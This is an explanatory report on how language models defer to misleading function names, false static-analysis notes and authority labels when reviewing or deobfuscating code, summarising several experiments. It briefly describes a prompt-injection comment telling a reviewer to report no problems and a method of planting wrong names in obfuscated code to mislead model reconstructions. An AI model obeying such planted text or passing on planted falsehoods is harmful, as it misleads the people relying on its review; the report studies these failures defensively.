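# How language models defer to supplied labels and earlier analyses in technical work

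## What it means to defer to a label or an earlier analysis

Programmers and security analysts give language models a great deal of code to examine, and the code rarely arrives bare. Names, comments, tags from earlier reviews and reports from other tools come with it, and some of them are wrong. Suppose that a programmer asks a model for a one-sentence description of this function:

```
def is_sorted_ascending(xs):
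    for i in range(len(xs) - 1):
        if xs[i] < xs[i + 1]:
            return False
    return True
```

A function named as a check for ascending order might return true for the list 9, 4, 1 and false for 1, 4, 9, so it tests for descending order. Perhaps somebody reversed a comparison sign, or copied the function and forgot to rename it. A model that answers "checks whether a list is in ascending order" has relied on the name, although the code contains enough information to answer correctly.

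In this report, a label is a name or short description attached to the thing being studied, such as a function name or a tag reading "safe". An earlier analysis is a finding, verdict, score or note that a person, tool or model made before the current task and that comes with it. A model defers when its output shifts further towards the label or earlier analysis than the material being studied supports.

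### Code, names and defects

An identifier is the name a programmer gives to a variable, parameter or function. Identifiers matter mainly to people reading the code. If the programmer replaces `is_sorted_ascending` with `f` everywhere, the program normally behaves exactly as before. The exceptions are mostly programs that look things up by name while they run. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) leave such cases out of their renaming experiments in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*.

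Before a program runs, a compiler often translates it into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor executes. Function names can survive in a symbol table, but developers often remove the table before release, which leaves little to help anyone trying to understand the program without its source code. *SoK*, a survey of language models in reverse engineering by Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), explains that assembly, the readable form of machine instructions, has no variables or types. A decompiler turns machine code back into C-like code, but it uses names such as var1 and var2 and often gets types wrong. An analyst or a tool may then replace these with better names, which are guesses but look the same as names the original programmer chose.

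Some developers also obfuscate their code, deliberately making it hard to read. Deobfuscation means recovering a readable version of obfuscated code.

A static analyser is a program that examines code without running it and reports properties or possible defects. It can wrongly report a problem (a false alarm), for example that an existing check is missing, or wrongly report that something is in order (a false assurance), for example that a missing check exists. Developers complain mainly about false alarms, but Liu and Gao (2026) point out in *Trusting the Tool* that the same tools can also report a check where there is none.

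Two rates describe how well a person or model finds defects. Recall is the share of defective items that the reviewer flags, and the false positive rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags by mistake. If a model reviews 100 functions with a security hole and 100 without, and flags 70 of the first group and 40 of the second, its recall is 70% and its false positive rate is 40%. Some papers instead report specificity, the share of sound items that the reviewer clears, which here is 60%. Neither recall nor the false positive rate means much alone, since a model that flags everything has perfect recall. One DeepSeek model in Liu and Gao's study found 78% of the vulnerable functions but cleared only 36% of the repaired ones.

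### Using a label without deferring to it

Programmers mostly choose names that match what the code does, so a model trained on their code should use names as evidence. Shen and colleagues call this reliance expected and often beneficial. Sometimes a name is the only evidence available, as when a snippet calls a function whose body is in another file. The name is then a reasonable basis for guessing what the function does.

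Deference to a name causes errors when the name and the code disagree. To see whether a model loses a useful hint or follows a wrong one, Shen and colleagues showed models a piece of code with two descriptions, one correct and one belonging to an unrelated piece of code, and asked which fitted. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, chose correctly 98.98% of the time, both with the original names and with neutral placeholders such as func0 and var0, so it did not need the names. When the researchers used names from the unrelated piece of code, its score fell to 76.11%. This drop is deference, because the code still contained enough information to choose correctly and the wrong names changed the model's answer. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, dropped from 92.84% to 81.35% with placeholders and to 52.39% with wrong names, so part of its loss with wrong names comes from missing a hint it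 had relied on.

Whether a model is right to follow a claim depends on how well the claim is supported at the time, not on whether it turns out to be true. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) insist on this standard in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, because good evidence can point to a wrong answer and a baseless assertion can happen to be true. When a label is true, a correct answer also doesn't show whether the model read the code or copied the label, which is why nearly all the experiments use false labels.

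If a test only counts how often a model follows false claims, a model can score well by rarely changing its answers, even when they are wrong. On factual questions, Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer suggested by the user 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, which makes Opus 5 look much better. But when the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. In half of those questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct.

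### Keeping the code fixed and changing the label

In the basic experiment, a researcher gives a model the same code twice, with a different label each time, and compares the outputs. Because the code doesn't change, any systematic difference must come from the label.

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, used this design on security review. They write the model's verdict as a function f(C, S), where S is the code and C is everything else in the prompt, then hold S constant and vary C. In one version C includes a sentence to the effect that an automated analysis had marked the code SAFE; in the other the word is VULNERABLE. They report two differences:

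- recall gap = recall with the alarming label − recall with the reassuring label
- false-positive-rate gap = false positive rate with the alarming label − false positive rate with the reassuring label

For Meta's Llama 3.3, on C and C++ functions, the recall gap was about 41 points and the false-positive-rate gap was about 45. The word VULNERABLE made the model flag far more of both vulnerable and safe functions, and the model got no better at telling them apart.

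Averages of this kind can hide changes in individual verdicts. When Shahriar and colleagues switched the supposed author of the code from a junior developer to a principal security engineer, the recall of Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely changed, but 12 vulnerable functions went from flagged to cleared and 15 went from cleared to flagged. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, but they are a good reason to compare verdicts function by function.

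Some of the gap may not be deference. An automated analysis is some evidence about the code, and a reviewer who could not decide by reading the code might be right to rely on it. A bare "SAFE" gives the model nothing specific to check. Liu and Gao avoid this problem by using notes that make precise claims about particular lines. According to one of their false notes, line 12 checks that a variable called `pps_id` is non-negative, but line 12 contains only `return -1;`. Anyone who reads that line can see that the note is wrong, so a model that accepts the note has gone against evidence it was given.

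The obvious comparison for a false note is no note at all, and it is a poor one. Any note, true or false, makes the prompt longer and points the model at a particular operation, which can change a verdict by itself. When Liu and Gao gave a DeepSeek model true notes about the relevant operations, its accuracy on repaired functions rose by 13 points compared with having no notes. If they had compared false notes with none, they could not have separated the effect of the falsehood from the effect of the pointing finger. So they compare a false note with a true note about the same operation in the same function:

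shift = P(verdict matches the false claim | false note) − P(same verdict | true note)

Suppose a model calls 30 of 100 vulnerable functions safe when the notes are true, and 42 of the same 100 safe when the notes falsely claim that the missing checks exist, a shift of 0.12. A shift of zero means the false notes had the same effect as true ones, and a negative shift means the model moved away from the claim. If true notes help the model, the shift also includes the loss of that help, which is a reason to test the model without notes as well. A model that already flags nearly everything also has little room to shift when given a false alarm.

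*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) applies the same idea to trivia. Each question appears in three versions, one without a note, one with a note in which a "verified source" endorses the right answer, and one in which that source endorses the wrong answer in the same words.

*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026), a small study of Claude Opus 5, shows how much the apparent authority of a tool result depends on what it is compared with. The model had to give the colour code assigned to an item, or abstain. When a false code appeared in the result of a tool call, the model adopted it in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the test four days later. When the false code appeared in one of the assistant's own earlier messages, the model never adopted it. In a third test, the user announced both records in advance and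 both arrived in the final message. The model then adopted the false code from plain text in 60 of 60 trials and from the tool result in 57 of 60. The earlier difference was real, but it came from comparing the tool result with a weak alternative, and the third test showed that plain text could be enough for the model to adopt a false code. The study covers only one model and one artificial task.

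### Repeated names, changed verdicts and skipped checks

Deference shows up in the output in several ways, and they call for different tests.

The model may repeat a wrong name it was given. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, reports that wrong but plausible names remain in the code the model reconstructs. The code can still compute the right result, but the damage comes later, when a person or another model reads the clean-looking code and believes the name. A researcher can detect this failure by searching the output for the planted name.

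The model may instead change a verdict, calling a function safe that it would otherwise have flagged, or the reverse. The recall gap and the shift both measure this kind of change. Shahriar and colleagues found that models often went from "safe" to "vulnerable" without being able to identify the actual vulnerability. Verdicts can also move away from the label. OpenAI's GPT 5.2 caught more vulnerable functions when an earlier analysis had supposedly marked them SAFE. The label did influence the model there, but in the opposite direction from deference.

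The hardest failure to see is when a model doesn't verify a note it was given. It restates the note as fact ("the static analysis notes confirm ...") and moves on to another part of the function. Its verdict may still be right, if it finds another problem or the note happened to be true, so this failure can't be detected from verdicts alone. Liu and Gao had to look for it in the text of the answers, using a rule that searched for phrases disputing a note, two language models as annotators, and a human review of 20 answers. They found that most of the models disputed false assurances less often than false alarms. They interpret this to mean that a model looks for a check when told it is missing, whereas a claim that the check is present "ends the search".

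### Sycophancy and hidden instructions

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user's stated views, or to please the user, at the expense of accuracy. It overlaps with deference when the label is the user's own opinion. Most labels, such as a function name in a file, don't express any particular person's opinion, so a model that repeats them isn't pleasing a user. Shahriar and colleagues exclude sycophancy from their study because it requires an explicitly stated user belief.

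Experiments with factual questions support distinguishing deference to users from deference to other sources. Kumar and Chopra found that a note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source" overturned 45–88% of previously correct trivia answers in seven of eight models. A user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer had less effect in most of them. Shapira and colleagues also found that models followed false claims from sources other than the user. When the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's answer more often than the user's. So a model trained not to flatter users may still defer to a file or a tool. These papers lean towards different views on how far the two behaviours share a cause.

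Deferring to a label also differs from obeying hidden instructions. In a prompt injection, someone plants a command in material that the model will read, such as a code comment telling the reviewer to report no problems. A label like "length checked by the caller" is only a claim, and the model errs if it accepts a false one. The distinction doesn't depend on intent, since an attacker can plant a false claim as easily as a command. It does affect defence, because a filter can look for text that gives the model orders, but a false comment about a length check looks just like a true one.

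### Who supplies the label

One large gap in the evidence is that few studies test labels supplied by the person asking for help, though this is often where labels come from in practice. For example, an analyst pastes in a decompiled function she has already renamed, or a developer writes that he has traced the crash to the parser. In most of the experiments on code, the label is a name or comment in the file, or the prompt attributes it to a tool or an unnamed earlier review.

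Two studies of software repair test how models respond to a wrong diagnosis. *XYEval* (2026) uses misleading suggestions about real repositories, such as a wrong root cause or a wrong file to investigate, written by a model with access to the correct fix. Each suggestion begins with "I think..." but is otherwise unhedged, as if the user had looked into the problem. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) gives the model under test an assertive note, in the style of a senior developer, that blames the bug on a real part of the code that didn't cause it. Both designs are close to how people talk to coding assistants. However, the notes in the second study also tell the model what to change and where, so a model that edits the wrong place may have believed the diagnosis or may only have followed the instruction.

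Results on factual questions offer indirect evidence about what would happen if the user supplied the label. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. They also found that a user's report of what a lookup tool had returned influenced most models nearly as much as the tool's own output. If the same holds for code, models should defer to a scanner's verdict pasted in by an analyst about as much as they would to the scanner itself. This needs testing on code, because answering multiple-choice questions is very different from analyzing a decompiled binary.

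## Misleading names in readable source code

Names in source code are convenient labels to experiment on because a researcher can change all of them without changing what the program does. Shen and colleagues did this in September 2026 with a renaming framework called Face/Off. They were looking for "lexical overemphasis", in which a model defers to names by giving the words in identifiers too much weight when the program's structure hasn't changed.

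### One program, four sets of names

Face/Off presents each program in four versions:

- with its original names
- with similar names, each close in meaning to the one it replaces
- with anonymous names such as func0 and var0, which give no hint of what the program does
- with confusing names, which come from an unrelated program, the donor

The researchers pick the donor at random and transfer its names by type and order of appearance. The donor's function name goes to the function, its first parameter name goes to the first parameter, and so on. In one of their examples, a function that computes the mean absolute deviation of a list (the average distance of the numbers from their mean) takes its names from a function called `even_odd_count`. It then begins like this:

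```
def even_odd_count(num: list[float]) -> float:
    even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
```

The second line still computes a mean. The researchers rename only what the program itself defines, because renaming an outside function could change which function the program calls. They don't check that the donor's names are wrong for the new program, so a "confusing" name may occasionally fit well.

They tested models on four tasks. In matching, the model decides whether a description fits a piece of code. In search, it ranks many pieces of code against a description, and the score is the average of 1/rank for the right piece (1 if it comes first, 1/2 if it comes second). In summarisation, it describes the code in one sentence, and a measure called ROUGE-L counts how much wording that sentence shares with a reference description. In completion, it finishes a half-written function, and the score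 is the share of functions that pass their tests. These are some of the results, all out of 100:

| Task | Model | Original | Similar | Anonymous | Confusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| Matching | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5 | 86.6 | 85.3 | 73.1 |
| Search | GraphCodeBERT | 94.0 | 86.8 | 79.8 | 45.8 |
| Summarisation | GPT-4o-mini | 17.8 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 13.7 |
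| Completion | GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |
| Completion | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 57.5 |

Donor names produced the lowest score for every model on every task. The other versions ranked less consistently. On the completion task, all four models did better with placeholders than with similar names, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did slightly better with placeholders than with the original names.

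In matching, the models lost accuracy mainly by rejecting correct descriptions. GPT-4o-mini accepted 77% of the correct descriptions when the code had its original names, 59% when it had placeholders and 39% when it had donor names. It still rejected nearly all unrelated descriptions.

The summarisation scores are less reliable. When Shen and colleagues shuffled all the words and symbols in a function, GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries still scored 15.0, about the same as for intact code with placeholder names. A model can apparently get much of this score by picking up words from the code without working out what the code does.

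Face/Off tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, which date from 2024 or earlier, and CodeBERT and its relatives, which are older still and which the researchers fine-tuned for some of the tasks. None of them is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. The paper is good evidence that the effect exists, but a poor guide to its size in the models programmers use in late 2026.

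### Lost or misled?

Shen and colleagues' test with two descriptions showed that wrong names can mislead a model that can work without good ones. The wrong option was the donor's description, so each wrong choice favoured the donor's meaning. Two larger models behaved much like GPT-4o-mini. With donor names, accuracy fell from 98.63% to 73.27% for Llama 3 70B and from 98.98% to 78.66% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, while placeholders made almost no difference to either.

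For summaries, the researchers compared what the model wrote about the renamed code with three descriptions: the correct one, the donor's, and one picked at random. If the names had merely confused the model, its summary should resemble the donor's description no more than the random one. They found this order instead:

similarity to random description < similarity to donor's description < similarity to correct description

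The summaries moved part of the way towards the donor. Because the measure counts shared wording, some of that movement may come from borrowed vocabulary rather than a changed understanding of the code.

Given the two misleadingly named lines of `even_odd_count` above, GPT-3.5-turbo completed the function with code that counts the even and odd numbers in the list and returns the difference. It completed the function correctly when given the original names or placeholders. In this case the wrong names changed what the finished program computes, which borrowed vocabulary can't explain. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

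### Which names matter, and when

Function names affect summaries the most. When the researchers replaced a single identifier, summaries scored 16.8 on average if it was the function's name, 18.5 if it was a parameter and 19.0 if it was a local variable. Repetition can't explain this, because a function name typically appears only once in the code, while a parameter appears about three times. Function names usually describe the purpose of the whole function, as a summary does.

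The names of outside functions seem to help too. Shen and colleagues added a line giving each outside function a neutral local name, then used that name in the rest of the code. GPT-4o-mini's matching accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 79.3% for anonymised code with a similar amount of inert code added.

Relying on names may help in all four tasks, since descriptions and identifiers often use the same words, so the researchers added a control task in which the code alone determines the answer. They chose 317 variables whose type (a number, a string, a list and so on) a reader can work out from nearby lines, and asked models to pick the type from 15 options. They changed only each variable's name, either to a placeholder or to a real name that usually goes with a different type.

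Replacing the original name with a placeholder or a wrong name made little difference. GPT-4o-mini got 82.6% right with the original name, 79.5% with a placeholder and 84.9% with the wrong name. None of the three models tested showed a statistically significant change in accuracy from the original.

Shen and colleagues conclude that names have less influence when the nearby code is enough to determine the answer. That is plausible, but the control also differed from the main experiments in other ways. It changed one name instead of all the eligible ones, and most of the variables had simple types. The control therefore can't show which difference reduced the effect.

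### Warnings and retraining

A warning should help if a model follows misleading names because it doesn't know they may be wrong. Shen and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt for code summarisation. One showed the model examples of renamed code with correct answers. The other said that the names might have been altered and told the model to replace them with placeholders before answering. Several models improved on confusingly named code, but none of the prompts raised performance to the level reached with the original names.

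For smaller models, the researchers changed the training data instead. CodeT5, a code model from 2021, scored 22.6 on code with its original names and 11.7 on code with donor names, a gap of about 11 points. Training on anonymised code cut the gap to about 6 points but also lowered the score on code with original names to 20.9. Training on an even mixture of original and anonymised code kept that score at 22.7 but raised the score on code with donor names to only 12.3.

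Training also helps explain an older finding. In *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) replaced names with random strings or with names shuffled from elsewhere, so that `bubble_sort` might become `aes_encryption`. They tested GraphCodeBERT, a relative of CodeBERT that also receives information about how data flows through a program. In a Java code search task, replacing function names with random strings lowered its score from 70.4 to 60.9, and using shuffled names lowered it to 58.4. On average, misleading names hurt performance slightly more than meaningless ones.

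The gap between the two was small, whereas in Face/Off the same type of model scored 34 points lower with donor names than with placeholders. A likely reason is that Wang and colleagues retrained the model on each renamed dataset. Training on shuffled names gives a model a chance to learn that names are unreliable, which it doesn't get if it is given wrong names only after training.

Even a single wrong name could mislead earlier models. *DOBF* (2021) describes a model trained to restore names to anonymised code. The model could tell a breadth-first graph search from a nearly identical depth-first one by whether the code took the next item from the front or the back of a list. When the researchers named one variable `queue` in the depth-first version, the model identified the function as breadth-first search.

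### What a program is for and what it does

Readers can often learn what a program is for from the names in its code, and this purpose can be hard to work out from the rest of the code. The names don't affect what the program does when it runs. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions about both what a program is for and what it does when it runs.

To test whether models could identify what code is for, researchers asked them to summarise Python classes from the ClassEval benchmark and solutions to programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o graded the summaries. Removing meaningful names lowered GPT-4o's score on the ClassEval classes from 87.3 to 58.7, and DeepSeek V3's from 87.7 to 76.7. On the contest problems, GPT-4o lost only about 3 points, because contest programmers tend to use variable names like `a` and `n`, so there was much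 less information to remove.

One of the classes implements the game Minesweeper. GPT-4o recognised the game when the code had its original names, but without them it gave a line-by-line description of updates to a grid. That summary is less useful, but it isn't a case of deference, because the model had no wrong name to follow.

In the execution task, the models had to predict a program's exact output. Most scores fell after renaming, even though names should make no difference to this task. The new names were placeholders, strings of look-alike characters, terms from an unrelated field such as medicine, or names that describe the wrong behaviour, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers. The misleading names were often not the most harmful. On contest problems, GPT-4o predicted 82.9% of outputs correctly with the original names, 82.3% with misleading names, 75.5% with placeholders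 and 68.7% with look-alike strings. All four models did worst on these problems with the look-alike strings. When a model has to trace a program step by step, names that are hard to tell apart seem to cause more trouble than names with the wrong meaning.

Familiar names can help a model recall a stored answer, so some of the drop in scores after renaming may come from lost recall. The researchers gave the models new inputs and counted how often a model still gave the output for the original input, which it might have seen in training. GPT-4o did this on 13 contest samples with the original names, but on only 2 with misleading names. A lower score therefore doesn't by itself show that the new names misled the model.

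In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) ran a similar test on more recent models, using short Python functions and names picked at random from popular projects. The score of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, fell from 99% to about 76%. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell only from 99.24% to 98.37%.

GPT-5.2's large drop probably reflects general fragility rather than a particular reliance on names. Its score fell about as far when Spiess and colleagues kept the names and changed the code in other harmless ways, and when they left the code alone and changed only the input. GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model, stayed near 97% when the inputs changed. The researchers used the default settings, and GPT-5.2 might have done better with settings that made it reason for longer.

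### People and models on the same functions

*The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether wrong names mislead people as much as they mislead language models. In the study, 50 computer science undergraduates read short Python and JavaScript functions and predicted what each would return for a given input. Each student answered 12 questions in up to 75 minutes, without running any code. The functions came in five versions: with their original variable names, with neutral names, with misleading names, with a scrambled control flow (the order in which the steps run), and with both neutral names and a scrambled control flow.

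The researchers made the misleading version using real names from other open-source code. They took all the names for one function from the same subject area so that the names seemed to belong together. For example, `fibfib`, which computes a Fibonacci-like sequence, became `smoothArea`, and its input `n` became `_lastNSecs`.

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen gave the same 20 functions to seven small open models in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (June 2026). The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the students and for the three models that did best on the original code.

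| | Original | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6 | 23.4 | 12.4 |

The two strongest models, both reasoning models, lost almost no points when the names became neutral but 11 to 12 points when they became misleading. The students lost about 2 points but worked more slowly, averaging 140 seconds on the original code and about a minute longer on the altered versions.

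The absolute scores of people and models aren't comparable, because the models' scores are averages over 21 prompts, some of which deliberately made the task harder, for example by limiting the answer to 50 tokens. The changes within each row are more informative, but they probably understate the harm of replacing a good name with a bad one. Every version except the misleading one gave the function a neutral name like `myFunct`, so none had a helpful function name, and function names mattered most in Face/Off.

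The most experienced students did better with misleading names, with scores rising from 40% to 56%, and none of the models showed a similar improvement. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen take this as a sign that experts reason from structure and not from names. The evidence for that is thin. The 50 students gave 600 answers, or about 120 for each version, and at most a few dozen of those 120 came from experienced students. "Experienced" here means an undergraduate with about a year or more of practice in the language.

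Reasoning models did resemble people in one respect, as both tended to fail on the same functions. Across tasks, the correlation between human and model accuracy was 0.30 to 0.47 for the reasoning models and close to zero for the other models.

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen examined whether misleading names make models confidently wrong, using a separate set of 50 problems and nine models. They measured confidence as the average probability that a model gave to the tokens in its answer, and counted wrong answers whose confidence was at least one standard deviation above the average for that model and prompt.

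The study found that misleading names had no general effect on the models' confidence in their wrong answers. Compared with neutral names, confidence rose on 24 problems and fell on 26. Confident errors were more common when the new names were especially far from the original meaning and much of the model's uncertainty was also on the identifiers. In that group, 10% of the answers were confidently wrong (8 of 80), compared with 5% (10 of 202) where both measures were low, but these counts are small. Accuracy differed more, at 21% in the first group and 32% in the second. The models had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how confident a much larger model would be.

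### Signs of the code's behaviour inside the model

When a model follows a wrong name, it may have failed to work out what the code does, or it may have worked it out and given the name more weight. Outputs alone don't show which happened, so *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the internal activations of five open models contain information about a variable's role, such as counting through a sequence, adding up a total or keeping the best value so far.

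The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that take the model's activations as input, to distinguish variables that have a given role from similar ones that don't. The probes ranked a variable with the role above one without it about 91% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers gave the variables neutral names, this fell by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, while a classifier given only the name dropped to chance. The activations therefore carry information, independent of a variable's name, about what the variable does.

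This evidence is limited because Vasson and colleagues replaced names with neutral rather than misleading ones and left the other identifiers and the comments in place. When they edited the code so that a variable lost its role, the probes usually scored the edited version lower but still classified about 70% of the edited variables as having the role. Information in the activations also may not affect the model's answer. Still, the result fits the idea that a model may have the evidence it needs but give it too little weight.

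### Good names still help

Good names help both people and models. Shen and colleagues cite research in which descriptive names helped programmers find defects faster. In Face/Off, the original names nearly always gave the best scores. *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?* (2025) advises developers who use AI assistants to choose descriptive and consistent names, but warns that very long ones may distract the model.

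*Variable names provide priors* (2026) measured the benefit of informative variable names on a different task, in which language models predict a number from a table of examples. It scored the predictions by R², which is 1 when they are perfect and 0 when they are no better than always guessing the average. Informative names raised R² by 0.299 when the model had 5 examples, but by only 0.030 when it had 100. So names helped most when the model had little other information, which agrees with the type-inference control, where the nearby code determined the answer and the name hardly mattered.

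Removing every name to guard against bad ones therefore has significant drawbacks, and Shen and colleagues don't recommend it as a general safeguard. It makes more sense when there is a specific reason to doubt the names. For example, a tool may have predicted them for decompiled code, or a model may have carried them over from obfuscated code. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* found that wrong names can persist in the second case.

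## Wrong names in obfuscated JavaScript

Obfuscating a program removes most of its names, but usually not all of them. JavaScript programs keep many of their settings as properties, which are the named parts of an object. For example, `config.repulsion` is the part of `config` called `repulsion`. Renaming a property could break the program, because other code may look it up by name. Kachalov's *JavaScript obfuscator* describes a free tool with over a million downloads a week. Socket's *JavaScript obfuscator* has an older list of the tool's default settings, with property renaming off and a string table on.

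The tool gives variables meaningless names and moves property names into the string table. Take this line:

```
push = config.repulsion / (d * d);
```

After obfuscation it might look like this:

```
_0x5e = _0x1c[_0x33e4(0x6b)] / (_0x2a * _0x2a);
```

The call `_0x33e4(0x6b)` fetches an entry from the table, here the word "repulsion". The tool can also encode or encrypt the entries, but the program has to decode them to run, so a determined reader can too. *CASCADE* (2025), which describes Google's JavaScript deobfuscator, treats hidden strings and method names as the greatest barrier to analysing such code.

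The tool can also flatten the control flow. It cuts a function into numbered pieces, puts them inside a loop, and uses a string such as "2|7|4|6|9|3|0|5|8|1" to set their order. In Kachalov's example, that string is stored in the table as two halves. Decoding the table therefore gives a reader clear English words but leaves the structure around them hard to follow.

To mislead people who copy the code, a developer can exploit this by putting in wrong names before running the obfuscator. If the developer renames `repulsion` to `attraction` everywhere, the program still pushes things apart, but the decoded table contains "attraction". In March and April 2026, Luis Guzmán Lorenzo tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 would carry names like this into its reconstruction of the code, and reported the results in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*.

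### Two programs and 192 runs

The main test program, about 130 lines long, draws a network by simulating physical forces. All the nodes repel each other, the links pull like springs, and damping slows the movement until the picture settles. Guzmán Lorenzo changed `repulsion` to `attraction` and `damping` to `amplification`, so both names meant the opposite of what the code did.

The other program uses A*, a standard method for finding the shortest route across a grid. A* extends whichever route has the lowest total of distance travelled plus estimated distance remaining. The estimate is called the heuristic, and Guzmán Lorenzo renamed it `penalty`. He also changed `diagonalCost` to `adjacentCost` and `neighbors` to `ancestors`, and swapped the names for the squares still to explore and the squares already explored.

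He began with 28 exploratory tests, running each once in Claude Code, where the model can run commands and edit files. He then made 192 automated runs without tools, in 50 conditions, most with three to six runs each. Nine of these runs used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and the rest used Opus 4.6. Only 15 used the pathfinding program.

A script scored the automated runs by searching the code in each answer for the planted names. It counted a wrong name as kept if it appeared anywhere in the code, even if the right name appeared too. The search also can't detect whether the model corrected a swap, because both names are in the code either way. The pathfinding results can therefore show corrections only for the names that he replaced outright.

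### Readable and obfuscated versions

Opus 4.6 handled wrong names well when the code was readable. In one exploratory test, four names had inverted meanings, and the model worked out the right ones from the signs in the formulas. In another, it noticed that the names of the node and link variables were swapped because the objects had the wrong fields for their names. It kept none of the nine planted names in these two tests. But when Guzmán Lorenzo obfuscated a program with about ten wrong names and gave it to the model in the same setting, all of them appeared in the reconstructed code.

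Each of these tests ran only once, and the automated runs had no readable version of the program for comparison. The contrast may also not hold for weaker models, since Le and colleagues found that small open models lost accuracy on readable functions with misleading names.

The evidence from obfuscated code is stronger. Guzmán Lorenzo tried three levels of obfuscation. The name `attraction` appeared in the answer in all 16 runs, including five at the lightest level. `amplification` appeared in all ten runs at the two lighter levels but in none of the six at the heaviest, where the obfuscator also split strings into pieces. The model probably couldn't reassemble that name, so its absence doesn't mean the model corrected it.

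### A wrong name with a correct comment

The model often described an operation correctly right next to the wrong name for it. The result looked roughly like this:

```
attraction: 4000,     // Repulsion force strength
amplification: 0.92,  // Velocity damping
```

Guzmán Lorenzo found this combination in 15 of 17 runs on the physics program. This suggests that the model kept the wrong names even though it understood what the settings did. The names can still mislead later readers, because a line elsewhere in the file that uses `config.attraction` may have no comment.

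The figure of 15 out of 17 is less reliable than the counts of surviving names. Guzmán Lorenzo judged the comments himself, knew which names were wrong, and had nobody else check his judgements. He says the 17 runs were all the applicable ones, but his other results include far more than 17 physics runs with a wrong name in the code, and he doesn't explain the difference.

### Asking the model to check the names

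To see whether an instruction to check the names would help, Guzmán Lorenzo tried four prompts on the obfuscated physics program, with three runs each:

- a plain request to deobfuscate the code
- a request to deobfuscate it and verify the names
- an instruction to verify that each name matches the maths
- a warning that the string table may be adversarial, with an instruction to cross-check each decoded name against the structure of the algorithm

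Both wrong names appeared in the code in all 12 runs. The model took 52.6 seconds when the prompt asked for checking and 36.6 seconds for the plain request, so it probably responded to the instruction in some way.

The paper reports 12 failures in 12 runs for verification instructions, but three of those runs used the plain request, so only nine tested the instructions. Nine failures in nine runs are enough to rule out a reliable fix but not a modest benefit. If an instruction to check cut the true failure rate from 100% to 72%, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of all nine runs failing.

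The results for this test also don't show whether the answers changed in other ways. An answer that used `attraction` in the code and then explained that the name was wrong would count the same as one that never mentioned the problem, though the difference would matter a lot to someone who had asked for a check.

### Asking for a new program instead

Guzmán Lorenzo suspected that the model was treating deobfuscation as a kind of translation. A translator keeps the names in the source text and may add a note to explain them. If so, the model should behave differently when asked to write a new program, so he compared three instructions on the physics program. The table shows how many of five runs had each name in the code.

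| Instruction | `attraction` (wrong) | `repulsion` (right) | `amplification` (wrong) | `damping` (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deobfuscate | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Rewrite with correct names | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Write fresh from scratch | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

When the model was told to write a fresh program, the wrong names almost disappeared. On the pathfinding program, they went from five runs out of five to none. This is the most useful result in the study because it shows that the model could produce the right names from the same obfuscated code.

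The middle row is harder to interpret. When asked for correct names, the model always supplied them, but the wrong ones usually remained somewhere in the code. The model may have renamed a setting in one place and missed it in another, or left a comment such as "formerly attraction", which a word search would count as keeping the wrong name.

Comments may also explain an inconsistency in the top row. The table has `damping` in all five "deobfuscate" runs, yet an appendix counts correct names in none of them. Both counts could be right if the script picked up the word "damping" from a comment in the code. The single `attraction` in the bottom row may not be an error, because a program like this also has a spring force that pulls linked nodes together, and "attraction" is a good name for that force.

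The translation idea fits these results, but so do other explanations. Guzmán Lorenzo acknowledges that the instruction to write a fresh program also gave the model more freedom over the whole output. The prompt also seems to have named the subject, because he reports changing it to refer to pathfinding instead of physics for the other program. If the prompt describes the program as a physics simulation, the model can use the usual physics names without recognizing that the string table is wrong. Separating these explanations would require naming the subject in the "deobfuscate" prompt as well.

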